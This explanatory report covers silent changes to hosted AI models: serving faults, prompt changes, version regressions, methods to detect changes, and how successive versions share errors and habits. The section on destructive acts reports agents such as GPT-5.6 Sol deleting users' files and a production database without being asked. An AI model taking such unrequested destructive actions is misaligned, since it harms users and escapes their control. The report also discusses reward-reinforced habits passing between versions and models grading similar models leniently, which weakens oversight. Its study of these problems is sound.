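| Agent program | Calls the model repeatedly and runs tools for it | Surface | API customers who write their own; users of a provider's agent only partly |

A bank that has built its own assistant on an API can rewrite its prompt or update its document search whenever it likes. But it shares the filters, routing and serving software with the provider's other customers, including those who pinned a different snapshot. A fault in any of these can affect old and new models at the same time, much as Channel File 291 affected several releases of CrowdStrike's sensor.

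A pinned model's behavior can also depend on which company hosts it. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so Azure can block a GPT-5 request that OpenAI's API would answer. Together AI serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

Customers can't rely on changelogs to learn about such changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers published a changelog, but only two of the nine flagged changes relevant to safety. Among the seven that also ran a chatbot, only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

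### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison republished, that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file with the same software. Clinton wrote, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," but drift did happen in the serving systems in August and September 2025.

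By then Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Three faults overlapped, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

| Fault | Cause | Models affected | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, with the last repairs by 18 September |
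| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | A change to the code exposed a compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, probably also some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August to early September; Opus 3 until 12 September |

At first, the misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. That share is higher than 16% because each user sends many messages. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too.

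The corrupted output was easier to see. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese character, or a program might contain a syntax error.

The third fault affected the choice of the next word. The serving software first ranks the candidates by probability and discards the unlikely ones. Anthropic spreads each model over tens of chips, which makes an exact ranking slow, so it used an approximate one. For some combinations of settings and *batch size* (the number of requests processed together), the approximate ranking was badly wrong and could discard the most likely word. A workaround added in December 2024 for a related problem hid this fault until 26 August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. Because the fault was in the serving software,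 a customer's choice of snapshot did nothing to delay it.

Anthropic had trouble finding the causes. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. The ranking fault could also appear or vanish when an engineer turned on a debugging tool. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change.

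*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident notice, listed the API, the Claude app and Claude Code as affected. On 9 September Anthropic described two faults and called both resolved. On 12 September it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3, and its full account on 17 September described three faults.

The choice of host protected customers better than the choice of model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. The other two faults did not affect either cloud. If a company had split its work between Anthropic's API and Bedrock, using Sonnet 4 on both, the faults would have affected almost none of the Bedrock half. If it had split its work between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on Anthropic's API, both halves could have produced corrupted output from 25 to 28 August.

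### Changes to Grok's instructions on X

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, which instructed it to give a particular answer on a political topic.

The July incident came from an official update. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that ran before requests reached the model, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the change added an outdated instruction to the system prompt, and Grok began imitating the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. On 8 July, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".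 KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model".

The two changes very probably didn't affect customers who called Grok through the API, because both concerned the bot on X and API customers supply their own system prompts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three altered Grok prompts that year and describe all three as changes for users of X. The evidence is indirect, since xAI's quoted statements don't mention the API.

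Users of X could not have postponed either change. Delaying updates by a day would have let them avoid one that lasted 16 hours, but the bot had no such setting. After the July incident, xAI published the new prompt on GitHub, so outsiders can read it but can't choose when it changes.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The clearest case from 2026 involves an agent program. In March and April, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that led users to complain about the quality of its work, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

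- On 4 March it lowered the default *effort*, the setting for how long the model reasons, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to save money by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier decisions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
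- On 16 April it added a prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The API itself was unaffected, so a company with its own agent program could use the same models without any of these problems.

The word limits show how a prompt can undo the separation between snapshots. Anthropic wrote them because its new model, Opus 4.7, was long-winded, but Claude Code also sent them to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In a later test, both Opus models did 3% worse on one set of tasks. A programmer who had stayed on Opus 4.6 to avoid early problems with 4.7 therefore got this problem on the day 4.7 came out. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

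Claude Code users could change the effort setting, and Anthropic had announced the new default in the program, but most users kept the default. The forgetting bug lasted 15 days and ended with version 2.1.101 of Claude Code. If the faulty code was in the program on users' machines, anyone who waited more than 15 days to update would have avoided the bug.

Anthropic's own checks again missed the problems. The forgetting bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Employees often used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public build. It has also promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that could make the model less capable. Some users should therefore get such a change before others, but Anthropic will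 choose the order.

### How outsiders detect a silent change

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unchanged model can therefore give different answers to the same question, so a monitor has to compare many answers to detect a change.

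Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests, drawn from a fixed set of prompts, to an *endpoint* (one model at one host). They turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers lie close together, and repeat the process every few hours. Then they compute the *energy distance* between the old answers and the new ones:

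energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

Suppose two old answers to a prompt are 0.28 apart on average, two new ones are also 0.28 apart, and an old and a new one are 0.30 apart. The energy distance is 2 × 0.30 − 0.28 − 0.28 = 0.04. To test whether 0.04 could be chance, the program pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If only one random split in a thousand gives 0.04 or more, the endpoint has probably changed.

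In controlled trials, this method took one hourly check to detect a switch to a different model, a newer version, different serving software or lower precision. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

Token probabilities offer a cheaper way to detect changes, where the host reveals them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and asked for a one-token reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, partly because the calculation depends on which other requests are in the same batch, so the researchers compared averages over 24 hourly readings. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway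 to many hosts, returned the probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does without them. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. At temperature zero a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the model always returns the same token.

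A customer can test for a change by sending five border inputs three times each. If each input has an even chance of returning either of two tokens and nothing has changed, the three replies to a given input agree with probability 1/4. The chance that this happens for all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so fifteen one-word replies are enough to raise a strong suspicion of a change. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

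### What the monitoring studies found

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. They counted a shift only if it was far outside the endpoint's usual range and changed the tokens' probabilities, on average, by a factor of at least about 2.7. This excluded smaller changes, so the true number is probably higher.

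Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. Anybody can download such a model and keep it unchanged, but a customer who rents it from a host depends on how that host runs it. The rates differed greatly between hosts. Fireworks had nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19 over a combined 6.9 years of observation. The average rate would predict about six for OpenAI, so this is unlikely to be luck, although the test is less sensitive on endpoints whose probabilities fluctuate a lot. One of the 37 suspected changes was to GPT-4o on Azure, where Microsoft runs the servers.

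The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

The border-input study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a case of product drift that a customer could have read about there. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. The causes of the other changes are uncertain.

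Leshin and colleagues compared hosts of one open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025 they detected no changes in the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm. In December they flagged a change at Parasail that customers could not have learned of from the model's name. The company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

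Differences between hosts also make cheating hard to prove. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the Llama endpoints tested did not match the published weights, though a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the host swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that honest hosts run the same model in many ways. A test that tolerates all of them can become too weak. With 200 requests, competing tests adjusted for this variety could not detect a host that answered 10% of requests with a different model.

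The same weakness applies to faults like Anthropic's. In the first weeks of the misrouting, 0.8% of requests were affected, so a monitor sending 15 requests a day would have reached a wrong server about once every eight days. These methods work best for changes that affect every request.

A single overall score can miss a change that affects only one kind of behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several tendencies in a model's answers under a pinned name. Over time, one fell by half while a closely related one did not change.

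### Which remedies give control over timing

Most of the proposed remedies help a customer find out about a change, and only some let the customer put it off:

| Remedy | Control over timing? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content-hashed versions | Yes, for the files the hash covers | Hardware, routing and the host's shared software |
| Disclosure of precision | No, it only reveals | When the host changes the precision |
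| Dated API versions | Yes, for the format of requests and replies | The model's behaviour |
| Outside monitoring | No, it only reveals | The cause of the change |
| Customer tests that block an update | Yes, if the old version is still available | Changes the provider has already made for everyone |

Replicate keeps earlier versions available under their own content hashes, so a customer can return to the exact files it tested. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run those files, and a hash cannot prevent a routing fault.

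Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model. Disclosure helps a customer choose a host or explain why two hosts give different answers. It would help more if the host also promised notice before changing the precision, or kept the old setting available for a while.

A dated API version keeps the format of requests and replies fixed, including details such as field names, so that a customer's program can still read the replies. Each request to Anthropic's API, for instance, includes a version date. Single features can also be dated. The command that Claude Code used to clear old reasoning had the date 15 October 2025 in its name, but this did not prevent the forgetting bug, because Claude Code was sending a valid command too often. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, no setting in the API controls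 the serving layer. A provider could in principle offer dated versions of its filters and serving software, but it would have to keep running the old versions, with any security holes they contain.

Customers who test a new model before adopting it can decide for themselves whether to switch. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest that each company write down what its application requires, test each kind of risk separately and block a new model that falls short. A company that generates database code might require that more than 95% of it pass the tests, that every structured reply have the right format, and that no code violate the security rules. Separate thresholds keep a better average from hiding one area's negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

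Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial of their own, testing 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models through the web app, with three to five runs per prompt. Database and login code stayed fairly stable between models, but structured replies often changed. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that could break a program expecting the old format. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed a test the next day. The researchers suspect a silent change in the infrastructure, but ordinary randomness could explain a single failure just as well.

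Randomness makes the threshold hard to set. If a new model produces correct code 97% of the time and the company requires more than 95 passes in 100 independent tests, the model will still fail the check almost one time in five. More tests would reduce these false alarms but make every update more expensive.

Blocking an update also helps only if the customer can stay on its current version, as with a pinned snapshot. If the provider has already changed a filter or the serving software for everyone, the same tests can only detect a problem, and the company needs somewhere else to send its requests. The Anthropic faults are a reason to keep the same snapshot ready on a second cloud, so that the company doesn't have to adapt to a different model during an emergency. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can delay changes to every part in the first table, but it also has to find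 and fix faults itself.

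## Do successive AI model versions make the same mistakes?

Two customers of the same AI provider can pin different snapshots and still get the same wrong answer. Pinning keeps them from failing together only to the extent that the two versions make different mistakes. Researchers measure how much the mistakes differ by giving both versions the same test and comparing the results item by item.

### Counting negative flips

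Suppose the old version of a model gets 20% of test items wrong and the new version gets 12% wrong. On 3% of the items, the old version was right and the new one is wrong. These are the negative flips, and the other figures follow from them:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 77% | 3% | 80% |
| Old version wrong | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Total | 88% | 12% | 100% |

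Both versions fail on 9% of the items, so three quarters of the new version's errors are inherited. If the errors were unrelated, both versions would fail on only 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%, of the items. The correlation between the errors, which is the r of the variance formula, measures how far the real overlap exceeds that figure:

r = (0.09 − 0.20 × 0.12) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 0.51

Papers divide the number of negative flips by different totals, so their rates aren't directly comparable. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all items, which gives 3% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the items that the old version got right, which gives 3.75%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a third measure, the share of the new version's errors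 that are negative flips, which is 25% here.

Suppose every copy in a fleet receives the same questions. If the whole fleet runs the new version, every copy fails on 12% of questions. If half the fleet stays on the old version, every copy fails on 9%, and only half fail on another 14%. Failures of the whole fleet become a quarter less common, but the average share of wrong answers rises from 12% to 16% because the old version is worse.

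### GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model name in the request. They asked each question 50 times because a model's answers vary at random, so a difference between single answers from two versions may be due to chance.

The questions came from three public tests: 500 on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics and 300 on following exact instructions. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and chance was unlikely to explain the change. To check this method, they shuffled the version labels at random 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question met these criteria.

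| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
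| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made some items worse, even where the average score rose, so a customer on GPT-5.4 would have avoided some of Sol's new errors. But most errors were not new. When Xu and Wu compared one randomly chosen answer per item from each model, 20 of the 500 answers on the knowledge test went from right to wrong between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 gets about 172 of the questions wrong, so nearly nine in ten of its errors were on questions that GPT-5.4 had also failed. The implied correlation between the two versions' errors is about 0.8, well above the 0.51 of the worked example.

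The overlap was smaller for instructions. Sol got about 118 of 300 answers wrong, including 47 that GPT-5.5 had got right. By the same rough calculation, GPT-5.5 had also got the other 71 or so wrong, which is around 60% of Sol's errors.

Staying two versions behind instead of one did not reliably increase the separation between versions. On the knowledge test, 22 answers went from right to wrong between GPT-5.4 and Sol, which are two versions apart, compared with 20 and 19 for the two single-version steps. On the instructions test, there were 31 such changes across both steps, fewer than the 47 in the last step. An N-2 policy (staying two versions behind) would therefore have added little to an N-1 policy (staying one behind) in these tests.

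Much of the change in following instructions was in formatting. The test is marked both strictly and loosely, and the loose marking allows small differences in layout. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking but only 0.04 points below under loose marking. Whether two versions fail together depends partly on what the customer's software accepts, as it did with GPT-4's code in 2023.

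After trying eleven tests, Xu and Wu picked ones on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Far fewer items would change on an easy workload, where every version is nearly always right. Customers who test a new version should also ask each question more than once. Across all the comparisons, 202 items got reliably worse, but when each version answered only once, just 87 of those items went from right to wrong.

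### Updates in other model families

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, compared successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Every version received the same instructions and graded how well a passage answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. An error is any grade that differs from the one a human gave.

Yu and colleagues describe their rates of negative flips as shares of the old version's correct grades, but the figures only add up as shares of all grades. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong, and moving back turned 21.8%. The difference, 15.1 points, is almost exactly the gain in accuracy between the two versions, as it should be if both rates have all grades as their base. On that reading, the average accuracy over the two test collections gives the inherited share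 and the correlation:

| Update | Old version's errors | New version's errors | Negative flips | Share of new errors inherited | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 52% | 51% | 2.3% | 95% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 57% | 50% | 4.8% | 90% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 47% | 42% | 5.7% | 86% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 77% | 62% | 6.7% | 89% | 0.4 |
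| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 41% | 54% | 22.6% | 58% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 42% | 63% | 28.0% | 55% | 0.4 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash graded almost identically, so Google probably removed very little variety, at least for work like this, when it began sending requests for 3.7 to 3.8 in October 2026. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini differed far more, but mainly because the newer model was much worse at the task with those instructions. A customer who had pinned GPT-4o mini would have avoided a bad update, which is the main benefit of pinning.

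These overlaps are probably somewhat too high. When a human grade is wrong and both versions are right, both count as wrong. Two versions also count as failing together when one grades too generously and the other too harshly.

Changing the prompt had a large effect on the rate of negative flips. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a longer method, in which the model scores how well the passage answers a list of smaller questions and those scores determine the grade. The rate fell from 28.0% to 11.5% for the update from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, but rose from 4.8% to 11.5% for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash. A correlation measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same two versions would behave with another.

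*MUSCLE* (2024) reported more negative flips when the new version scored only slightly better than the old one, whereas the smallest Gemini updates had the fewest. Both findings can be true because a small gain in score can come from a small change to the model, or from a large change whose gains and losses nearly cancel.

If customers could predict the negative flips, they could keep the old version running and send it only the requests that the new one was likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old version was less confident on items that flipped than on items that stayed right, using updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared random pairs of one item that flipped and one that stayed right. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the old version was less confident on the flipped item in 74% to 84% of pairs, depending on the update. On MBPP, a set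 of programming exercises, the range was 48% to 70%, where 50% is chance.

The researchers then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Of three examples they describe, only one showed a clear improvement, a gain of 1.8 points on a small programming test. In the other two, the old version corrected some of the new version's errors but made others that the new version would have avoided. The researchers chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a customer would probably do worse.

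### Models from different developers

Most research on shared errors compares models from different companies. It indicates how much a customer might gain by using a second provider instead of an older version, but it can't measure how often two releases of the same model make the same mistakes.

In their 2025 study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This matters to anyone who compares two models' answers as a check, since two different wrong answers at least reveal a problem. They used two large sets of multiple-choice results:

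| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Increase for two models from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

On the Hugging Face data, models with the same basic architecture agreed another 7.6 points more often. The effect of sharing a company is surprisingly small compared with how often models from different companies agree. But "same company" covers unrelated models as well as successive versions, so the overlap between two neighbouring releases could be much greater. One closely related pair, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and its Llama 3.2 90B vision model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's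 Palmyra X V3, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. If the models' choices had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors, but the models' choices were clearly not independent.

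Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity on an earlier one called *error consistency*. That earlier measure takes the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

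In the worked example, the observed agreement is 77% + 9%, or 86%. By chance it would be 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12, or 72.8%, so k is about 0.49. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to each option. They applied the refined measure to 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They left out pairs from the same developer, because one model may be a further-trained copy of the other. The trend therefore applies to models from different companies and doesn't show whether an updated model repeats its predecessor's mistakes.

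Another of their experiments did include models from the same family. Nine models marked other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama got 51% right on the multiple-choice form of the test and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A company that uses one version to check another from the same family may get similarly lenient marks.

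Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict shared errors without marking any answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a compression program, which saves space by exploiting patterns in text. If C is a text's compressed size, and xy is response x followed by response y, the distance between the responses is:

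distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. The distance is (700 − 400) / 500, or 0.6. If they had fewer patterns in common and compressed to 850 bytes together, the distance would be 0.9. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the characters in each response and compressed the result to measure how much of the distance came from length and choice of characters. They call the rest *inferred generative-process diversity*.

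Pairs of models with more of this diversity shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. When groups of five models voted on each answer, groups chosen for diversity got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. These figures pool models from 20 providers, but the method needs only the models' responses, so a customer could use it to compare an old snapshot with its successor before relying on one as a backup for the other.

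### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models were in effect "a single oracle with noise". But the method makes a high correlation likely, because it defines an error as the estimate minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be 0.5 too high on every event that didn't happen and 0.5 too low on every event that did. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects the difficulty of the questions.

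Jo and colleagues, whose objection to such estimates came up in the first section, turned this into a general argument. They used *item response theory*, which examiners use to analyse exam results. It gives the probability that model j answers item i correctly as

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Only agreement beyond this prediction counts as excess correlation. Once Jo and colleagues let some items be harder than others, most of the excess that Kim's and Goel's methods had found shrank, and some of it became slightly negative.

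Suppose a fifth of the items are hard, and that the old version fails on 75% of them and the new one on 60%. If the two fail independently on hard items, both fail on 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, of them, which is 9% of all items. If the old version also fails on 6.25% of the easy items and the new one on none, the overall error rates are 20% for the old version and 12% for the new one, with 3% negative flips. These figures match the worked example, so differences in difficulty alone can produce its correlation of 0.51.

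But estimates of question difficulty can also hide a shared defect. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models only, the correlation between those models almost disappeared, but it returned when they added models from other companies. If every model in the data comes from one family, a weakness they all share looks the same as a hard question. The inherited shares in the GPT-5 and Gemini comparisons have this ambiguity because each comparison includes only models from one family.

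An operator deciding whether to split a fleet between versions can ignore the cause of shared failures at first, because both versions fail on 9% of the items whatever the cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, since a second provider can help with mistakes specific to one model family but not with questions that every model gets wrong.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why models that share training data can fail on the same cases. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a rare group that deserves a loan, and several lenders train their models on the same 1,000 random examples. The chance that the data contain nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. All the models may then reject applicants from that group, however accurate they are otherwise. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls to about 0.7%.

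Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, retraining on the same examples cannot remove this kind of failure and more data is needed. Retraining can help when random choices during training caused the failure. Their theorem covers several models trained on one dataset, but developers normally add data between versions. A gap in the data that nobody has noticed may well remain after the additions, and the next version would then inherit the fault.

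### Habits that pass from one version to the next

A new version can also inherit a style or tendency that no test of right and wrong answers would detect. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Early testers noticed the tendency again in GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote that it had grown gradually over several model generations, without the sudden drop in a test score that usually points to a fault.

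ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from the training of "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select. A reward meant for good answers also favoured creature metaphors. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit then spread to the other personalities and to later models. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a habit once a reward has favoured it, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training material.

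Customers on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 could therefore see the same quirk, and pinning either version would not have avoided it. People noticed the goblins because they were odd. If a reward favoured a less visible behaviour, such as skipping a check before acting, that behaviour could pass from version to version in the same way for longer before anyone noticed.

In that case the training material openly mentioned the creatures. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass through material that appears to have nothing to do with it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment:

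1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. The lists never mention cats.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on those lists.
4. When somebody asks for the student's favourite animal, it often answers with cats, sometimes in the teacher's enthusiastic style.

The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also with a small open-weight Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues found it when teacher and student came from the same base model (the model before fine-tuning), but not when the base models differed. Filtering the lists for mentions of cats would remove nothing, since there are none.

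This condition makes the effect more relevant to successive versions than to competing products. If a developer builds two versions on the same base and trains the second partly on the first one's outputs, a hidden trait could pass from the first to the second. This shouldn't happen if the developer starts from a new base, but customers usually can't tell which approach the developer took. The title of the 2026 paper also suggests that subliminal learning may depend on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. If so, the effect would matter less for versions that a developer trains in full.

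### Destructive acts by agents

Wrong answers on a test are a poor proxy for the failures that operators of AI agents fear most, such as deleting files nobody asked the agent to touch. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a July 2026 post on a personal blog, collects complaints about such failures by GPT-5.6 Sol. One user reported losing nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up task, and another reported losing a production database after the model decided to run "destructive integration tests". In every case, the user had given the agent full access to the machine without a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

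Such complaints don't show how often deletions happen, because nobody counted the tasks that went well, and they include no comparison between Sol and GPT-5.5. Xu and Wu did compare the two models, but none of their 900 items involved files that the model could delete. Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on the knowledge test in the same summer that users were reporting the deletions. A test item needs one answer, while a deletion is one step in a long task and depends on the permissions the user gave, the agent program and everything the model has done so far.

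The data company Toloka made a closer comparison, running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows, five times each. Xu and Wu report that Toloka found individual tasks on which the newer model did worse. Toloka titled its account "GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting." The title suggests that unrequested actions were among the problems.

OpenAI has treated data loss as a lasting risk of its coding models. Its safety reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI, 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex each have a section on avoiding data-destructive actions, and the GPT-5.3-Codex report lists data destruction among the risks that OpenAI addresses through specific safety training. Such training could stop a new version from inheriting the mistake, because the developer is trying to change this one behaviour between versions. A faulty reward like the one behind the goblins could cause a mistake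 to carry over from one version to the next.

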